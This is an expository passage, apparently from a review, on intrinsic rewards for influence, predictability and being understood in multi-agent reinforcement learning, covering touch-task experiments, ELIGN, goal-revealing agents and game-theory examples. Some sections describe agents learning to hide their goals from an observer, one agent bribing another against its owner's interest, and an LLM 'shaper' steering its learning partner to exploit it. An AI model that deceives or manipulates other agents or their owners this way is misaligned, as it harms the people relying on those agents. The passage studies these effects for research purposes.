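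The shadow is a better test. An agent can earn a little reward by keeping still while the shadow passes and then moving across it, but the partner cannot feel this and so cannot respond. The agents earned some reward from shadows but still preferred each other.

Fernando and colleagues conclude that rewards of this kind "cannot be achieved typically with inanimate objects". Their task does not include objects that move by themselves, which are the most likely counterexamples. An agent could earn reward for copying an object that swung back and forth in a regular rhythm. It could also learn to time its own movements so that each swing looked like a reply. Lenay and Stewart's experiment with people and Di Paolo and colleagues' simulations both used recordings of a partner's earlier movements as a control. The same control would show whether the DeepMind rewards favour things that respond over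 things that only move.

### Why one half of the drive seemed unnecessary

The researchers expected agents to need both rewards, since an agent that seeks influence needs a partner willing to be influenced. But when they removed the impressionability reward, the agents touched each other as often as before.

Fernando and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that the agents learned to take turns, so each had a chance to influence the other. The second is that, on a circle where agents interact only by touch, an agent that influences its partner also stays within the partner's reach, so the partner can more easily influence it in return.

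Turn-taking may make the impressionability reward redundant for a simpler reason. Suppose A moves, B moves in reply, and A moves again. B's move responds to A's first move and prompts A's second. If B replies in a regular way, A earns a reward for influence, and if A then replies to B in a regular way, B earns one too. Each agent's response is also its next attempt to influence the other, so responsiveness needs no separate reward as long as the exchange continues.

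The researchers point out that this would not hold if one agent spoke once and the other could not answer. They also found that removing impressionability did harm when only one agent had an outside task to gain from. So the result shows that two agents with equal roles can do without the impressionability reward, but it may not apply to a teacher and a learner.

### Hand-picked events and familiar partners

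Fernando and colleagues specified much of how the influence and impressionability rewards are calculated, although the rewards are meant to work without anyone specifying what the agents should say to each other. They treated changes in the buzz as the events that count, set the length of a turn at two steps, and took keeping still as the sign that an agent is paying attention. They call the calculation "somewhat contrived" and name several things it misses.

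The program misses delayed responses, because it only counts those that come within the same four-step chunk. A person, by contrast, may be pleased that a friend has picked up one of their expressions a week later. The program also misses joint movement. If an agent keeps moving right for more than two steps and the buzz does not stop, the other agent must be moving along with it. That would be excellent evidence of a partner, perhaps better than an exchange of touches, but the program ignores it because the buzz never changes. The program also assumes that an agent knows which sensations it caused itself. An infant would presumably have to learn this, and when both agents move at once, it is not always clear which one caused a sensation.

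As an alternative, the researchers propose measuring mutual information inside a neural network that has learned to infer which action led from one observation to the next. Such a network would tend to represent whatever the agent can affect, so the agent could discover for itself which events matter. The reward might also be harder to interpret than one based on changes in a buzz, because the agents might find a regularity in the network's features that raises the mutual information but that no person would call communication.

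Because each agent learns with a single partner, the choice of reward may also affect how well it would do with a stranger. Imitation at least gives every pair the same rule, to do what the partner just did. Agents can earn the general reward with any consistent rule, so when one agent starts moving, its partner might learn to start too in one pair and to stop in another. Timing could cause more trouble, because two agents from different pairs might both have learned to move first and wait for a reply. They would then keep moving at the same time, and neither would be still long enough to feel an answer.

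The researchers propose training agents with randomly drawn partners, which should favour habits that work with many of them. It could also slow learning, because an agent would see less of how any one partner responds. How well this training works would matter to the researchers' larger argument, because people use primary intersubjectivity to get to know someone new. A drive that produces only routines specific to one pair of partners would not explain that.

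### Rewarding effects on teammates

Most later researchers who reward agents for affecting each other do so to help a team with a task. They have had to decide which effects to reward, a problem that hardly comes up in the touch task.

*MIR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for giving its teammates something new to observe. In one of the paper's mazes, an agent has to open a door before its teammate can reach the exit, and the team receives no task reward until every agent has arrived. Opening the door may show the first agent little new, but it changes what the teammate sees. The extra reward is therefore the novelty of the teammate's observation, which a network estimates by comparing it with what the teammate has seen before.

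Chen and colleagues added this reward to two existing methods that reward an agent for novelty in its own observations. It improved the first method's score in 14 of 15 mazes. With the second method, it improved the score in ten, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. In a maze of 12 by 12 squares, it raised the first method's score from 0.13 to 1.44, out of a maximum close to 2. These scores are the best averages each method reached, so they give little idea of how a typical run would go. The researchers warn that the reward may get in the way when a task does not require teamwork, and that it has difficulty with long-delayed effects.

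In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to deal with delayed and harmful effects. In one example, two predators hunt together. If the first gives way, nothing useful happens at once, but the second may reach a better position a few moves later. If the first blocks the second's route, it has a large effect, but the prey escapes.

Their method extends the "what if" comparison of Jaques and colleagues over several steps. A learned model of the game predicts how the teammates' situations would develop after the agent's actual action and after several alternatives. The average difference between these futures is the effect score c. A second quantity, κ, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the team's latest move improved its prospects in the task:

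r_int = λ · κ · c

If an action has an effect score of 0.8, the agent earns 0.72λ when κ is 0.9 and 0.08λ when κ is 0.1. Yu and colleagues report average gains over leading earlier methods of 26.9% in simple pursuit and navigation games and 10.1% in small StarCraft battles. The comparison uses information about the whole game during training, but the trained agents act on their own observations.

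This method solves the problem of harmful influence by using the task to determine κ, so without a task it could not motivate agents to interact for the sake of interacting. The DeepMind rewards work without a task, but they would be just as high for an exchange that left one of the agents worse off.

Two further papers reward an agent for effects on the team's shared situation. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts how much an agent's action will change the parts of the environment that respond to it directly, and compares this with the average change from the actions it might have taken instead. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, reward each agent for what it alone adds to the team's exploration, so that agents do not all search the same places. The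 paper reports faster learning when rewards are rare, especially in tasks that need close coordination. Both methods use the logic of the influence reward, but neither requires a teammate to respond.

Research on empowerment distinguishes controlling others from helping them. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, an agent that maximises its own empowerment treats other agents as interference. When the researchers joined two such agents by a tendon, the stronger dominated the weaker, but two agents of similar strength cooperated. In a simulated flock, 125 agents with this motive split into two bands heading in opposite directions. An altruistic agent instead acts to increase what another agent can do, which differs from increasing its own influence over that agent. Opening a box for a trapped partner increases both, while threatening the partner with a fine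 increases only influence.

### Whether influence amounts to being understood

Influence and understanding often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A sudden noise makes people jump without their understanding anything, while someone already leaving a building may fully understand a fire warning without changing what they do. An agent rewarded for influence would therefore be rewarded for making the noise but not for giving that person the warning.

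In the *Cleanup* example, the other agents arguably understood the signal. The agent's movements carried information about apples, and the others used it to go to the right place. An observer can check this by looking at whether apples were there. In the touch task, when B responds regularly to A's touch, B has detected the touch and has a policy that depends on it, but B has not correctly inferred anything about A's goals or beliefs.

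*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests a slightly different measure, which uses the mutual information between one agent's action and its teammates' decisions to estimate how much more certain the teammates become about what to do. This is closer to the everyday idea of communicating successfully. But teammates can also become more certain because they have been misled, so this measure would still need to be combined with a test of whether they were right.

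Fernando and colleagues could reply that they are only trying to explain the earliest kind of engagement. A two-month-old who exchanges sounds with a parent probably has no message to convey, and being understood at that age may consist of little more than getting a fitting response. They could also say that a drive does not have to detect understanding directly. As in Stern's account of early development, an infant who simply likes getting responses could be drawn to people, because they respond more than anything else around the infant.

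This defence seems reasonable for infants, but it depends on surroundings in which responses are a reliable sign of a mind. It is weaker for artificial agents because reinforcement learning tends to find the easiest source of reward, which in the touch task was a short routine that two networks could repeat. Richer surroundings would give agents more to communicate about, but also more ways to get regular responses without communicating. It would be harder to explain a partner's behaviour as a reflex if the partner could act before it had time to react, so the researchers also tested their agents with a delay between observing and acting.

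## Rewarding an agent for being predictable

An agent that responds to its partner too early to be reacting must have anticipated what the partner would do. Fernando and colleagues use this idea in their last test of the drive to be understood. Other researchers reward agents for behaving as those around them expect, or for making their goals easy to infer. The main difficulty is that an agent can also become predictable by doing very little.

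### Anticipation faster than reaction

The idea comes from conversation. If someone begins "Would you like to come" and the listener finishes with "for dinner", the speaker knows that the listener foresaw the question. An agent rewarded when its partner anticipates its actions would have a reason to act predictably.

Fernando and colleagues added a two-step delay between each agent's observations and actions, and kept the influence and impressionability reward unchanged. An agent's action at step 10 can then depend on what it observed up to step 8, but not on what it observed at step 9. If the action nevertheless fits what happened at step 9, the agent's policy must in some sense have anticipated it.

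The agents still strongly preferred each other to shadows and fixed objects. They earned less reward than agents without the delay, but touched each other more. They learned to move around the circle together, occasionally stopping and catching up. This may explain both results, because agents that travel side by side touch at every step, but the buzz doesn't change, and only changes count towards the reward.

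This is weaker evidence of anticipation than it seems. The program compares the first two steps of each four-step chunk with the last two, so an agent that senses a change on the second step may have just enough time to react on the fourth. The paper reports the total reward but not how much of it came from responses too early to be reactions.

Two agents could also pass the test by following a fixed sequence they had learned, in which they take turns to move and some turns start the buzz while others stop it. What an agent felt while keeping still would then predict its next action, even if neither agent used what it felt. The agents could probably follow such a sequence, because they know their exact positions and last actions and can remember earlier steps.

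The reward limits how much they could gain from this because it is given for increases in mutual information. A perfectly regular sequence would yield only the small amount left over from the pseudo-counts. To get more, the agents would have to vary the sequence together, which is difficult if they ignore each other.

It is debatable whether a learned rhythm counts as a model of the partner. Fernando and colleagues claim anticipation only "in an implicit sense", and a policy that fits a partner's habits contains some information about that partner. But finishing someone's sentence depends on what they have said so far, and a fixed rhythm doesn't depend on what the partner has just done. An experimenter could test whether an agent is responding to its partner by changing the partner's rhythm halfway through an episode. An agent that uses the partner's earlier movements to predict later ones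 should adjust, while one that only follows a rhythm would carry on.

### Matching the neighbours' expectations

*ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), short for "expectation alignment", rewards agents directly for being predictable. The idea comes from zoology, where some researchers think swarms coordinate without a leader because each animal predicts its neighbours and adjusts to them. In one of the paper's examples, several agents have to occupy an equal number of goals, but each can see only what is nearby, and they tend to head for the same goal. If each agent went where the others expected, such as to its nearest goal, the others could look for other goals.

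The reward for agent i is

r_int = −(1/|N(i)|) Σ ‖o′ᵢ − fⱼ(oᵢ, aᵢ)‖

Here N(i) is the set of agents that i can see, including i itself, and |N(i)| is its size. Agent i observes oᵢ, takes action aᵢ and then observes o′ᵢ. Agent j's model, fⱼ, is a network that predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The double bars are the distance between the predicted and actual next observation, and the sum runs over every j in N(i). If the errors for three agents are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the reward is −0.10. The reward is highest, at zero, when every prediction is right.

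The agents train separately, so agent i has no access to fⱼ. It uses its own model instead, and gives that model only the part of its observation that j can also see, written oᵢⱼ:

r_int = −(1/|N(i)|) Σ ‖o′ᵢⱼ − fᵢ(oᵢⱼ, aᵢ)‖

This almost meets the condition that an agent may use only its own data, because the only other information the agent needs is how far its neighbours can see.

Training repeats four steps:

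1. The agents play a batch of episodes with their current policies, and the program stores what each agent observed, did and observed next.
2. Each agent trains its model to predict its next observation more accurately.
3. Each agent calculates r_int for a sample of the stored steps and adds it to the task reward, giving r = r_ext + β·r_int. The weight β is 1 divided by the number of values in an observation.
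4. Each agent adjusts its policy to earn more of this combined reward.

The formula does not quite match the example that motivates it. Suppose agent i is next to a goal and runs away from it, which would surprise a neighbour. The model receives i's action as an input, so it can predict the result just as well whether i runs away or moves to the goal, and the reward does not penalise the surprising choice. Most of the error will come from things i's action does not determine, such as where other agents move. The reward therefore favours situations whose outcome the agent can foresee, rather than actions that others expect.

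### Gains and losses

Ma and colleagues tested three versions of the reward. One uses only the agent's own view, another averages over its teammates' views as well, and a third reverses the sign for opponents. They compared these with the task reward alone and with two curiosity rewards, which increase with the same prediction errors that expectation alignment penalises.

Each game takes place on a flat surface:

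- *Cooperative navigation*: three agents try to cover three goals.
- *Heterogeneous navigation*: two large, slow agents and two small, fast ones try to cover four goals.
- *Physical deception*: two agents try to reach a goal without showing an opponent which landmark it is.
- *Predator-prey*: two agents flee from two slower opponents.
- *Keep-away*: two agents try to occupy a goal and keep two opponents off it.

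The table shows the average task reward over five training runs, and higher is better throughout.

| Reward added to the task reward | Cooperative navigation | Heterogeneous navigation | Physical deception | Predator-prey | Keep-away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 139.07 | 284.42 | 93.60 | −4.72 | 4.58 |
| Curiosity, own view | 133.93 | 286.22 | 68.80 | −6.50 | 11.88 |
| Curiosity, team's view | 125.42 | 262.28 | 85.31 | −3.57 | 9.54 |
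| Predictability, own view | 155.88 | 292.34 | 69.91 | −7.58 | 12.84 |
| Predictability, team's view | 141.04 | 311.67 | 101.72 | −7.69 | 2.96 |
| Unpredictability to opponents | – | – | 92.20 | −2.51 | 19.46 |

The best score in every game came from one of the three versions of the reward, but not always the same one, and picking the best of three after the fact makes the method look better than it is. In cooperative navigation, the own-view version beat the task reward alone by about 17 points. The standard errors of the two averages, which indicate how far chance might have shifted them, were 5 and 14, so the gain is uncertain. In physical deception, the same version scored about 24 points lower than the task reward alone, with standard errors of 5 and 9, so the loss is better established than the gain.

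The team version did better than the task reward alone in the same game, so predictability in general probably did not cause the loss, even though it could reveal the goal.

The theory also doesn't easily explain why the own-view version succeeds in cooperative navigation, because that version takes no account of what neighbours expect. It may help simply by steering agents away from confusing situations. Ma and colleagues do report some evidence of better coordination. When they started all the agents at the same distance from every goal, so that their positions didn't suggest who should go where, agents trained with the own-view version again covered the most goals. Agents without the reward tended to move towards the same goal. When agents met partners from other training runs, those with the reward also did better on average than those trained on the task alone.

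### Opponents, and neighbours of a different kind

Against opponents, the reward becomes

r_int = +(1/|N_adv(i)|) Σ ‖o′ᵢₖ − fᵢ(oᵢₖ, aᵢ)‖

where N_adv(i) is the set of opponents that agent i can see and k is one of them. The agent now gains when its model mispredicts what it and the opponent can both see. This version did best in predator-prey and keep-away. It also scored highest in a small football game, at 0.025 compared with 0.020 for the task reward alone, though one of the curiosity rewards reached 0.024.

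The similarity to curiosity is not surprising, since both methods reward prediction errors and the model again takes the agent's own action as input. Unpredictability did not always help more when the teams grew. With four agents fleeing four predators, agents rewarded for predictability from their own view averaged −9.14, while those rewarded for being unpredictable to opponents averaged −21.37 and those given only the task reward averaged −28.75.

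Using an agent's own model in place of its neighbour's makes most sense when the agents are alike. Suppose a large agent moves 0.05 per step and a small one moves 0.10. The small agent, judging by its own experience, would expect the large one to move 0.10, an error of 0.05. But the large agent uses its own model, which correctly predicts 0.05, so it earns the full reward for being predictable despite the error its neighbour would make.

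The results are consistent with this problem. In heterogeneous navigation with four agents, both predictability rewards did better than curiosity. With six agents, they scored 647 and 639, above the task reward alone (617) but below the better curiosity reward (703). Ma and colleagues suggest that neighbours of several sizes and speeds were harder to predict, and that the prediction errors produced misleading rewards. When they added random noise to the models' predictions in a separate test, performance fell as the error grew, but the error accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in performance.

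### Predicting teammates and being predicted by them

An earlier method penalises the surprising choices that expectation alignment mostly lets pass. Roy, Barde and colleagues (2019), in *Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained each agent to maximise

J = J(task) − λ₁·(its errors about teammates) − λ₂·(teammates' errors about it)

Each error is the squared difference between an agent's action and a teammate's prediction of it. The weight λ₁ sets how hard an agent tries to predict its teammates, and λ₂ sets how hard it tries to be predictable to them, so the drives to understand and to be understood can be adjusted separately.

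Suppose B expects A to push with a force of 0.4, but A pushes with 0.9. The squared error is 0.5², or 0.25. The λ₁ term moves B's prediction towards 0.9, and the λ₂ term moves A's push towards 0.4. B predicts from its own observation, without being told what A did, so an unexpected choice counts against A. The drawback is that the training program has to compare one agent's prediction with another agent's policy, which neither agent could do from its own data.

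Roy and colleagues tested the two parts separately by setting λ₂ to zero for some agents. In *Spread*, where three agents try to cover a set of landmarks, the average score was 159 for plain agents, 183 for agents that learned to predict each other, and 216 for agents that also made themselves predictable. The standard errors were between 6 and 12 over ten training runs. In this task, learning to predict others and becoming predictable improved the score by similar amounts.

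The same changes lowered the score in *Compromise*, where two agents are physically linked but each has its own landmark to reach. It fell from 18.1 to 12.9 when the agents learned to predict each other, and to 8.8 when they also became predictable. *Compromise* was the only one of the four games in which the agents' interests partly conflicted. In another game, where two agents chase a prey, neither change made a clear difference.

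### Revealing or hiding a goal

An observer may care less about an agent's next move than about what it is trying to achieve. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent, Alice, to make her goal either easier or harder to infer. A second agent, Bob, does not know the goal and has to work it out by watching her. Alice maximises

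J = E[r] + β·I(A;G | S)

where r is her task reward and I(A;G | S) is the mutual information between her action A and her goal G when the observer knows her situation S. If β is positive, she earns more by revealing her goal, and if it is negative, she earns more by hiding it.

The mutual information has the same form as in the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, with Alice's goal taking the place of the influencing action:

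I(A;G | S) = E[ D( π_g(a | s) ‖ π₀(a | s) ) ]

π₀(a | s) = Σ p(g) · π_g(a | s)

The distribution π_g gives the probability that Alice chooses each action when her goal is g. π₀ averages these probabilities over her possible goals, so it describes what someone who did not know her goal would expect. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

Suppose Alice starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid, and her goal is equally likely to be in the top left or top right corner. If she always sets off towards the side where the goal is, her first move reveals 1 bit, enough to identify the goal. If she goes to the correct side only 80% of the time, it reveals 0.28 bits. If she always starts by going straight up, it reveals nothing.

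This example shows that revealing a goal can make an agent's next action harder to predict. An observer who does not know Alice's goal can predict her first step if she always goes up, but has to guess it if she heads for the goal. When she heads for the goal, her first step makes the rest of her route clear.

Strouse and colleagues also tried a version for observers who can see where Alice is but not which actions she takes. It uses I(S;G), the mutual information between her position and her goal. If she visits a square in 30% of her steps with one goal and 10% with the other, her average is 20%. Finding her there is log₂(0.3/0.2), or about 0.58 bits, of evidence for the first goal. The program calculates this by counting how often she visits each square with each goal.

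They tested both versions on a 5-by-5 grid with goals in the top corners. They trained Alice alone, then fixed her policy and trained Bob to reach the correct goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice had learned to hide her goal than when she had learned to reveal it. With no reward for either, his time was in between but closer to the revealing case. Hiding her goal did not lengthen Alice's route, because she could go up first and turn later. They trained ten Bobs for each Alice and reported the best one, so the results describe a capable observer.

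In a second game, Alice could pick up a key that opened only one door, or hide her goal by taking a longer route to a master key that opened both. When she was rewarded for hiding it, she learned to take the longer route in about half of the training runs. Bob then reached the door before her or at the same time in far fewer than half the episodes. When Alice had no such reward, or was rewarded for revealing her goal, he did so almost every time.

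Alice can calculate her reward from her own goals, policy and movements, so the reward meets the condition that an agent use only its own data. She needs no model of Bob and never meets him during training. But she would earn the same reward if nobody were watching, so it gives her no evidence that anyone has understood her. Strouse and colleagues point out that the mutual information is only an upper limit on what Bob could learn, and that he might be unable to decode it.

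### Agents that do little

A reward for predictability penalises only H(A|O), the uncertainty about an agent's action A that remains once an observer has used everything it knows, O. The agent can therefore maximise this reward by doing nothing. Mutual information, H(A) − H(A|O), avoids this problem because it also rewards the agent for varying its action. The next table compares three agents.

| Agent | H(A) | H(A\|O) | Reward for predictability | Mutual information |
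|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves half the time, observer guesses right 80% of the time | 1 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| Moves half the time, observer always guesses right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward for predictability gives a motionless agent as much as an agent that acts often and is perfectly understood. An agent that is still learning can expect to be understood only most of the time, so it gets more reward by doing nothing. If the reward is mutual information instead, the motionless agent gets the least.

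The results of Roy and colleagues show the beginnings of this solution. Early in training, the agents' actions were small only because of how their networks were initialized, and their errors in predicting teammates were small too. The errors grew only when the agents started to take larger actions.

The DeepMind reward counts only changes in contact, so two motionless agents earn nothing. An Alice rewarded for revealing her goal can't earn that reward by never moving either, because her actions must differ between goals. An Alice rewarded for hiding her goal could hide it perfectly by never moving, so only the reward for reaching the goal makes her move.

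Expectation alignment also depends on the task reward, because the intrinsic reward alone would be highest for an agent that stayed where nothing unexpected happened, perhaps out of sight of everyone else. The agents in the *ELIGN* experiments had an external reward, although the abstract suggests that agents can learn to collaborate without one. Even with a task reward, an agent might learn to stay away from others before it first reached a goal and was rewarded for it. A small β reduces this risk but also weakens the effect of the intrinsic reward.

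### Conventions and road crossings

More recent researchers have specified what the reward requires to be predictable. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards one agent in the card game Hanabi for following conventions that human players use. For example, if the agent has nothing clearly better to do, it earns a reward for discarding the card that the convention specifies. Its teammates can then infer more about the game from what it discards. The agent would not earn this reward by doing nothing. However, a person has to write the convention down first, so the method would not explain how agents could invent one.

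In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent for making the outcome of an encounter predictable. In their game, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for every change of speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50 points, but in a collision the vehicle ends up with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

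The researchers first recorded 3,456 encounters between people and trained a network to predict whether the pedestrian would cross first, the vehicle would cross first or the two would collide. The entropy of this prediction measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is 1.58 bits when all three outcomes are equally likely, and 0.57 bits when one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each. Entropy fell quickly in successful encounters and stayed high until late in those that ended in a collision.

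They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with a penalty of

0.010 × max(0, E − 5.27)

where E is the entropy added up over the encounter so far. The threshold of 5.27 separated the best human encounters from the rest. An agent gains nothing from this term by becoming still more predictable once E is below the threshold, so the penalty gives it less reason to be passive than a reward for predictability without limit would.

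By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for an agent trained on the task alone. It is unclear how much of this reduction came from predictability, because the same agent was also rewarded for the two players' combined welfare and for complementary behaviour, in which one claims priority and the other yields. Its penalty for risking a collision was also twice as large. Its total entropy settled at about 2.5, well below the threshold under which the predictability penalty would normally be zero, so something other than that penalty must have kept it there.

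Yang and colleagues also gave language models written instructions for the same game. Models told to put avoiding collisions ahead of crossing first had fewer likely collisions, but became less likely than people to cross first. This is a milder version of doing little, and the harm was limited because a player who yields keeps most of its starting points. In live games with people, the researchers used small networks, each trained to copy one of these models. The network that copied the cautious model did fairly well, but one that copied a model given instructions based on predictability, complementary behaviour and each side's advantages scored 12% more in total.

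Predictability also doesn't determine who should go first. Among networks paired with copies of themselves, those whose instructions left out each side's advantages consistently scored lower. Two identical agents need a difference in their situations, such as which is closer or faster, to decide which one crosses and which one waits.

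## Effects on cooperation between agents

When two agents have equal roles, neither has a special reason to lead the other. In their final experiment, Fernando and colleagues made the roles unequal by giving only one agent a task, which depended on where the other agent went. They tested whether the drive to influence and be influenced would be enough to make the agent without a task help.

### A task that rewards only one agent

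At the start of each episode, agent 0 sees a number, randomly +1 or −1, that agent 1 never sees. If it is +1, agent 0 earns 1 for every step that agent 1 spends in the top half of the circle (positions 0.5 to 1.0) and loses 1 for every step that agent 1 spends in the bottom half. If it is −1, the two halves swap. An episode lasts 100 steps, so agent 0 can earn from −100 to 100, and would average about zero if agent 1 ignored agent 0. Agent 1 earns nothing from the task, which makes the task harder than a signalling game, in which the receiver shares in the payoff.

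When the researchers added the influence and impressionability reward, agent 1 went to the half where agent 0 needed it, which it did not do without the reward. The paper shows this with training curves and sample episodes but gives no success rate, so it is hard to tell how reliably agent 1 cooperated.

Agent 1 can learn about agent 0 only through the buzz, so agent 0 must have guided it by touch. Fernando and colleagues conclude that agents can create a new language game in this way. But the agents could get the same result with a simpler routine, in which agent 0 goes to the correct half and exchanges touches only there, and agent 1 stays wherever the touching is. Agent 1 would then be following a reward, without having learned that any pattern of touches means "top" or "bottom". This routine would be much less useful in a harder version of the task where agent 0 had to stay in the opposite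 half.

The researchers then removed the impressionability reward, so that both agents earned intrinsic reward only for influence. This had not changed how often the agents touched when neither had a task, but here they spent less time together and agent 0 did worse at its task. Fernando and colleagues explain that agent 0 has more difficulty influencing a partner that is rewarded only for influence. They compare influencing and being influenced to teaching and learning, although only the teacher benefits in this task.

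Removing the impressionability reward also reduces the total reward that agents can earn from each other. Agent 1 may have followed less because it had less incentive to be influenced, or just because contact earned it less reward overall. Doubling the influence reward while removing the impressionability reward would help to separate these explanations. Removing the impressionability reward from only one agent at a time would show which agent's impressionability matters.

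### Contact as a form of payment

Fernando and colleagues write that agent 0 learns to reward agent 1 through interaction. Contact works as a reward because agent 1 values it and agent 0 can provide or withhold it.

Suppose contact is worth 0.1 per step to agent 1, and agent 0 offers it only in the top half. Agent 1 gains 0.1 per step by following agent 0 there if it gives up no other reward, and 0.06 if it gives up a reward worth 0.04 per step. If it has to give up 0.15, it loses 0.05 per step by following, so it should stay where it is. In general, agent 1 will follow only while doing so means giving up less than 0.1 per step.

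In the experiment, agent 1 gave up essentially nothing by following, because it had no task and movement carried no penalty. The result therefore shows that contact can lead an agent to follow when it has no competing incentive. An experimenter could measure how large an incentive contact can outweigh by rewarding agent 1 for staying in the wrong half and raising the reward until it stopped following.

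Unlike money, contact also rewards the agent giving it, so agent 0 loses nothing by giving contact but loses reward by withholding it. Suppose contact is worth 0.1 per step to agent 0, and agent 1 is in the wrong half. Agent 0 can join it there and earn −1 + 0.1 = −0.9 per step, or stay away and earn −1. If agent 1 comes over after ten steps of this, agent 0 has given up 1 but then earns 1.1 per step instead of −0.9, so it recovers the loss in a single step. If the task were worth only 0.01 per step, recovering the same loss would take 50 steps, half an episode. An agent with a strong drive for contact and a minor task may therefore be unable to withhold contact for long enough.

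These figures are based on a constant value for contact. The actual reward shrinks once a routine has settled, so agent 0 would have to keep varying the exchange to keep rewarding agent 1.

### Cooperation or control

The paper says that agent 0 learns to "manipulate/guide" agent 1, without specifying which. Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperation as agents finding ways to improve their joint welfare. Agent 0 earns its task reward and agent 1 earns an intrinsic reward from contact, so the result fits this description if intrinsic reward counts as welfare.

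This becomes less clear when agent 1 works for someone. Suppose its owner gains 0.08 for every step agent 1 spends in the bottom half, and the designers have given agent 1 that reward plus a drive for contact. If agent 0 offers contact worth 0.1 in the top half, agent 1 will go there. Its combined reward rises by 0.02 per step, but its owner loses 8 over 100 steps. From the owner's point of view, agent 0 has bribed agent 1 with something that has no value to anyone else.

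Behaviour alone may not reveal which motive is at work. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the same action could come from a wish to help, harm or manipulate. They model an agent's total reward as

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward, n is the number of agents, the sum runs over the rewards of the others, and λᵢ measures altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λ gains from harming others.

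If agent 1 knew which half agent 0 wanted, it could move there and raise agent 0's reward from −1 to 1. With λ = 0.05, this would add 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to agent 1's reward, the same as the contact in the earlier example. An observer of this pair alone could not tell a slightly altruistic agent from a selfish one rewarded for contact. Pairing each agent with a partner that needed help but never offered contact would distinguish them, since only the altruistic agent would keep helping.

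Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a more general version of this point. An observer can recover the agents' own rewards up to a constant if it sees each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough. In the best case, it is enough to add one agent to a pair and watch all three pairs. Their model assumes that the agents know one another's rewards, but agent 1 does not know the rewards of others.

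The drive also works differently if only one agent has it. If agent 1 lacks it, agent 0 cannot use contact as a reward. If only agent 1 has it, agent 0 can still reward agent 1 with contact, and can now withhold contact without losing anything itself. A partner without the drive could therefore exploit an agent that has it. Fernando and colleagues did not test such mismatched drives, and they leave for later work what happens when two agents calculate mutual information differently.

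### When being understood helps

An agent may benefit from being understood even if it has no drive to be understood. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with a one-sided assurance game between two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose between problems C and D. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column works on C | Column works on D |
|---|---|---|
| Row works on C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row works on D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

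Column prefers problem C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as both agents work on the same one. If Row knows what Column prefers, both choose C and earn 1.

Suppose instead that Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose C or D. Row then expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D, so it chooses D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. Row would choose C only if it were more than about 52% confident that Column would. Column would gain 0.5 by making its preference known, and Row would gain 1.

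If Column can work this out, it has a good reason to tell Row, and an intrinsic reward adds little. A drive to be understood would be more useful to an agent that cannot foresee the benefit, for example because it has not yet discovered what it and the other agent could do together.

Being understood can also help an exploiter. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Dafoe and colleagues use these payoffs:

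| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| A goes straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose B is timid and always swerves, but A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will go straight. A expects 0.7 from swerving and 0.6 from going straight, so A swerves and both get 1. If A finds out that B is timid, A goes straight instead. Understanding B better therefore raises A's payoff to 1.5 and lowers B's to 0.5.

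If B had instead irrevocably committed itself to going straight, it would want A to know, because A would then swerve and B would get 1.5. Whether an agent benefits from being understood therefore depends on what others learn about it and what they can do with the information. A reward that always favours being understood does not account for either. Dafoe and colleagues warn that understanding a target's weaknesses makes coercion easier. Oguntola and colleagues' deception game is a small example of better prediction helping one side at the other's expense.

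Mutual understanding does not help agents cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs in the same paper, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A shared drive could change this if it added a reward of more than 0.5 that agents could earn only by cooperating with each other, because cooperating with a cooperative partner would then earn more than defecting.

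### Agents that adapt to their partners

An agent that responds to its partner can also learn the wrong things from it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with two copies of a small language model, both learning by reinforcement as they played simple games. The ordinary learner updated its policy after each episode of 20 rounds. The other copy, called the shaper, updated only after five episodes and could see a running count of their results, so it could learn how its own behaviour changed what its partner learned.

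The table gives average rewards per round after training. In Stag Hunt, two players do best if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a hare gets a smaller reward without needing help.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

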